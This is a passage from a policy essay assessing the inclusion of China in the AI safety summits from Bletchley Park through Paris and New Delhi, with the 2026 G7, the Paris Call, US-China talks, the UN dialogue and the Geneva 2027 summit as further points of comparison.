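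The statement also covered France's presidency of the G7 in 2026. France said it wanted to involve "major emerging countries, including China" in a coordinated response to weak growth, economic imbalances and gaps in economic governance, and it named the International Monetary Fund as its partner. Macron was reportedly considering inviting Xi to the G7 summit in Evian, but given these economic aims, the idea, if serious, seems to have had little to do with AI.

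In a preview of the summit, Kirton (2026) described a different proposal for the guest list, in which Australia and South Korea would join most of the summit and President Trump would join only for the few subjects he was prepared to discuss.

China did not attend when the G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June 2026. AI was a main subject of the last day, when company heads joined the leaders for a working lunch. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with smaller companies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Every G7 country therefore had at least one company at the lunch, while no Chinese company took part.

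The week before, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had suspended both models for all customers to comply. Euronews (2026) reported that Western allies had realised they too could lose access to the best American technology at a moment's notice. Macron urged the United States to share its cutting-edge AI and urged the wealthy democracies to regulate it together (WGAU, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). He also warned of non-cooperation between democracies (Médias24, *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

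Macron therefore aimed his appeal to democracies mainly at Washington. He wanted the United States to stop excluding its allies, and China had no part in that dispute.

It is still a change of tone from Paris, where the organisers had wanted all leaders to discuss all concerns and had cited the G7's own process as an example of the problem. But they had also written that "one single governance initiative is not the answer", and France had never stopped using forums without China. During the Paris summit, it hosted ministers from the 44 members of GPAI, which still did not include China. The French foreign ministry listed seven more states that had expressed interest in joining, including Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda, but not China.

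France also continued to argue for wide participation. In New Delhi in February 2026, Bouverot said that holding the summit in India showed AI was not the privilege of a few nations or corporations, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). Evian looks more like a second, narrower forum than a sign that France had changed its mind.

France's actions that November are harder to reconcile with the Paris summit. On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. They commit to developing a common framework for evaluating these models, with particular attention to cyberattacks,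 chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris statement of 2025 had left out these subjects, and this time Britain signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Neither account makes clear whether France had invited China.

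Sunak had started from nearly the same premise about risks that cross borders and concluded that China must be invited. France now works on frontier risks mostly with partners and keeps the very large meetings for access, development and investment. Britain divided the Bletchley Park summit in a similar way between its first and second days. But Britain had China's signature on a description of the dangers of frontier AI before it withdrew into a smaller group. France did not get one at its own summit, despite its warmer relations with Beijing.

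## What the invitations achieved: three disputed points

Neither Britain nor France said in advance what would count as success in inviting China. People have since disagreed mainly about whether attending changed China's behaviour, whether long guest lists produce weak texts, and whether another forum would do better.

### Did attending the summits change what China does?

The clearest case is the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but recommends no policies. A panel of experts comments on the drafts. The UK government's list of panel members, updated in July 2025, describes them as nominees of the 30 nations invited to the summit, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD.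 China therefore got its seat because Sunak invited it to the summit.

China has used the seat. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) names Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee and Saif Khan of the Commerce Department as the American one. Two scientists from Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the industry reviewers. Both governments still had nominees in July 2025. But the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the nominating countries and not the United States, which had declined to back it. Truss had doubted that China would abide by anything agreed at the summit, but China stayed with this project even though the United States, Britain's closest ally, left.

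The second edition is also narrower, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The work thus moved closer to the dangers Sunak had stressed, and China stayed involved.

Staying requires little of Beijing, however. Panel members only give technical feedback, and the findings do not bind any government. Chinese companies have also become less involved. Zhipu is missing from the 2026 edition's 18 industry reviewers, and no other Chinese company has replaced it.

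Zhipu's record on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is less encouraging. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made these voluntary promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining how it would assess severe risks and the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

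Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Zhipu does not appear to have been one of them. It was not alone, since at least four of the original 16 did neither that year. Its case still supports the critics, because the summit secured a Chinese company's signature but apparently not the framework that the company had promised.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is harder to judge. Chinese institutions presented it around the Paris summit in February 2025 as their counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It connects existing universities and research bodies and is not a new state laboratory for testing models. The summit gave its founders a date and an international audience. They also had a reason to want such a body because China was not in the international network of AI safety institutes, which included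 nine countries and the EU's AI Office.

Still, some of the Chinese work on safety was under way before the Paris summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written before the summit, lists Zeng's affiliation as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The summit may explain when the association appeared, but it does not explain why Chinese researchers were interested in safety.

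A more recent collaboration raises the same problem. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and China's large telecoms companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had informally reviewed the second safety report. He and Zeng had already published a joint paper in 2020 on cooperation between cultures in AI governance, so Bletchley Park did not bring them together.

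Britain's invitation gave Chinese scientists a place in a lasting project, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed what Chinese companies build or what Beijing requires of them. It was probably unrealistic to expect much more from a British invitation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) credits Britain with the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China, but notes that Britain lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

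### Do long guest lists weaken the text?

Critics of very large summits can point out that warnings about severe harm faded as the number of signatories grew from Bletchley Park to Paris and New Delhi. But the comparison looks different when it includes the ministers' statement from Seoul and the Paris Call that Macron launched in November 2026.

| Text | Countries | China signed? | US signed? | Treatment of severe risks |
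|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic harm, with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | No | Yes | Agreement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Yes | No | One short paragraph on safety, without weapons or loss of control |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary measures and shared technical tools, without the Bletchley warning |
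| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 | No | No | Commitment to a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |

India organised the New Delhi Declaration around seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. Another is secure and trusted AI, whose main project is a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use. This may well help a government buying AI for its hospitals, but the concerns of 2023 were very different.

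China's presence does not explain the change, since China signed both the strong warning at Bletchley Park and the weak paragraph in Paris. A narrower suspicion, that China is reluctant to go beyond describing severe risks, fits the table better. The two texts in which governments did go further, from Seoul and from Macron's meeting in 2026, are the two that China did not sign. But the United States did not sign the Paris Call either, so this reluctance is not unique to China.

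The number of countries is a more plausible explanation. Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit open to everyone could lose its focus and struggle to reach agreement, as large international institutions often do. But many of the countries added in Paris were EU member states, which are unlikely to have insisted on removing the warning. The EU itself had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts special duties on developers of models that pose systemic risks. Poorer countries are not an obvious obstacle either, since Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the Seoul statement on thresholds.

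The host's agenda explains most of the difference. France deliberately chose a different subject from Bletchley Park's. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes all four summits as reflecting their hosts, with a focus on existential risk at Bletchley Park, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi.

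Under the same president, France produced a text that left out severe risks in 2025 and one almost entirely about them in 2026. This is close to an experiment on group size, but France changed the subject and shrank the group at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The two tend to go together, because a host that wants a hundred countries to come will choose subjects that matter to all of them. Size therefore has some effect, but mostly through the agenda.

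American policy probably mattered too. The United States had signed the Bletchley warning under President Biden, but the Trump administration showed little interest in safety at the Paris summit. By the time of the New Delhi summit, a host who wanted both the United States and China to sign a statement had good reason to leave severe risks out of it, whatever China thought of them.

### Would another forum do better?

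Velasco and colleagues want to keep the summits but divide them into two tracks. Their memo has 30 authors, including Bengio, Zeng and Robert Trager, who had defended cooperation between rivals at the time of Bletchley Park, but according to the memo not all of them agree with every recommendation. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, which would also be the focus of any political declaration. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover the use of AI in the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

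The proposed participants in Track 1 are 15 countries and the EU: the 11 participants in Sunak's testing talks at Bletchley Park, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. China would therefore be in the small meeting, whereas Britain had excluded it from the talks at Bletchley.

The argument for doing so is strong. The governments in Track 1 have jurisdiction over most of the companies that build the most capable models, so an agreement among those governments could change what the companies do. Negotiation is also more practical among sixteen participants than among a hundred. Countries without an AI industry would still have Track 2, and they already have a voice in the UN. Interim meetings would let officials check on earlier promises, which might have put some pressure on companies such as Zhipu.

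The proposal also has two weaknesses. Velasco and colleagues admit that it is not straightforward to decide which countries count as leading in AI, and those left out may see the choice as biased. The second weakness is that Track 1 would require more trust, because it would take up cross-border risks and the convergence of regulations, where a government that breaks its word does more damage than one that only signs a description of risks. Truss's objection would therefore be stronger there than it was at Bletchley Park. India did not adopt the idea and instead asked everyone to sign one declaration covering all its themes.

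#### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to talk directly about AI. After Trump and Xi met in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

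The United States and China can discuss matters between themselves that no AI summit has handled. The summit texts cover only civilian uses of AI, but Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries can also warn each other privately about an accident and bargain over American controls on chip exports. If the main danger is a race between the two leading AI powers, talks between them deal with it more directly than any summit Britain or France could host.

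They are also hard for outsiders to check. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Bletchley Declaration was weak, but it is public. A deal between Washington and Beijing would also give Britain, France and everyone else no say in rules that affect them.

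The direct talks between the US and China do not seem to depend on how well the two countries get on in larger meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that they were moving further apart in those larger meetings between the May agreement and the September meeting. A summit is still useful when the direct talks break down, because a third country can invite both sides without either having to ask for a meeting.

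#### The UN dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). All UN member states can take part by right, so a host doesn't have to defend inviting China and can't leave out Poland. This is the most obvious forum for anyone who shares the French worry about excluded countries.

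The UN also has a scientific panel. According to the United Nations Information Center, its 40 members, appointed for three years from February 2026, will publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two experts each from China and the United States, so American scientists are included even though their government left Bengio's project. The panel also includes experts from Russia, Iran and Pakistan, none of which was at Bletchley Park.

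So far the two scientific efforts complement each other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed their scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, leaving it to cover the broader effects of AI. The political meetings overlap more. A summit with over a hundred countries and an agenda of access, skills and development does much the same job as the UN dialogue, but is less representative and takes up the same ministers' time. A small summit on frontier AI does a job the UN dialogue is badly suited to. The growth of the UN process therefore weakens the case for very large summits more than the case for inviting China to a small one.

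#### What Switzerland has said about Geneva in 2027

Switzerland has chosen a broad range of topics and participants for its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with equal emphasis on prosperity for all and the safe use of AI. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, says in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that participants will come from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. Preparatory events will be open to the same groups. The Swiss Federal Council adds in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes.

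Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told the UN dialogue that Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation by all countries, including developing ones. At the same meeting he spoke for about 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year, and listed arbitrary surveillance among the threats from AI. Truss had cited much the same concern as a reason to keep China away.

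Officials also stress neutrality. Katharina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry said the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected that value, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", Swissinfo reported. Velasco and colleagues had recommended neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to come. However, their proposed rules would have prevented Switzerland from hosting, since only Track 1 members could bid and their suggested list includes the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, but not Switzerland.

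None of these Swiss statements mentions China or names any country that will be invited. Inviting a Chinese delegation would be consistent with everything the organisers have said about neutrality and participation. They have not yet said whether the delegation could discuss frontier AI with the Americans in a small meeting or only attend large sessions with a hundred others.
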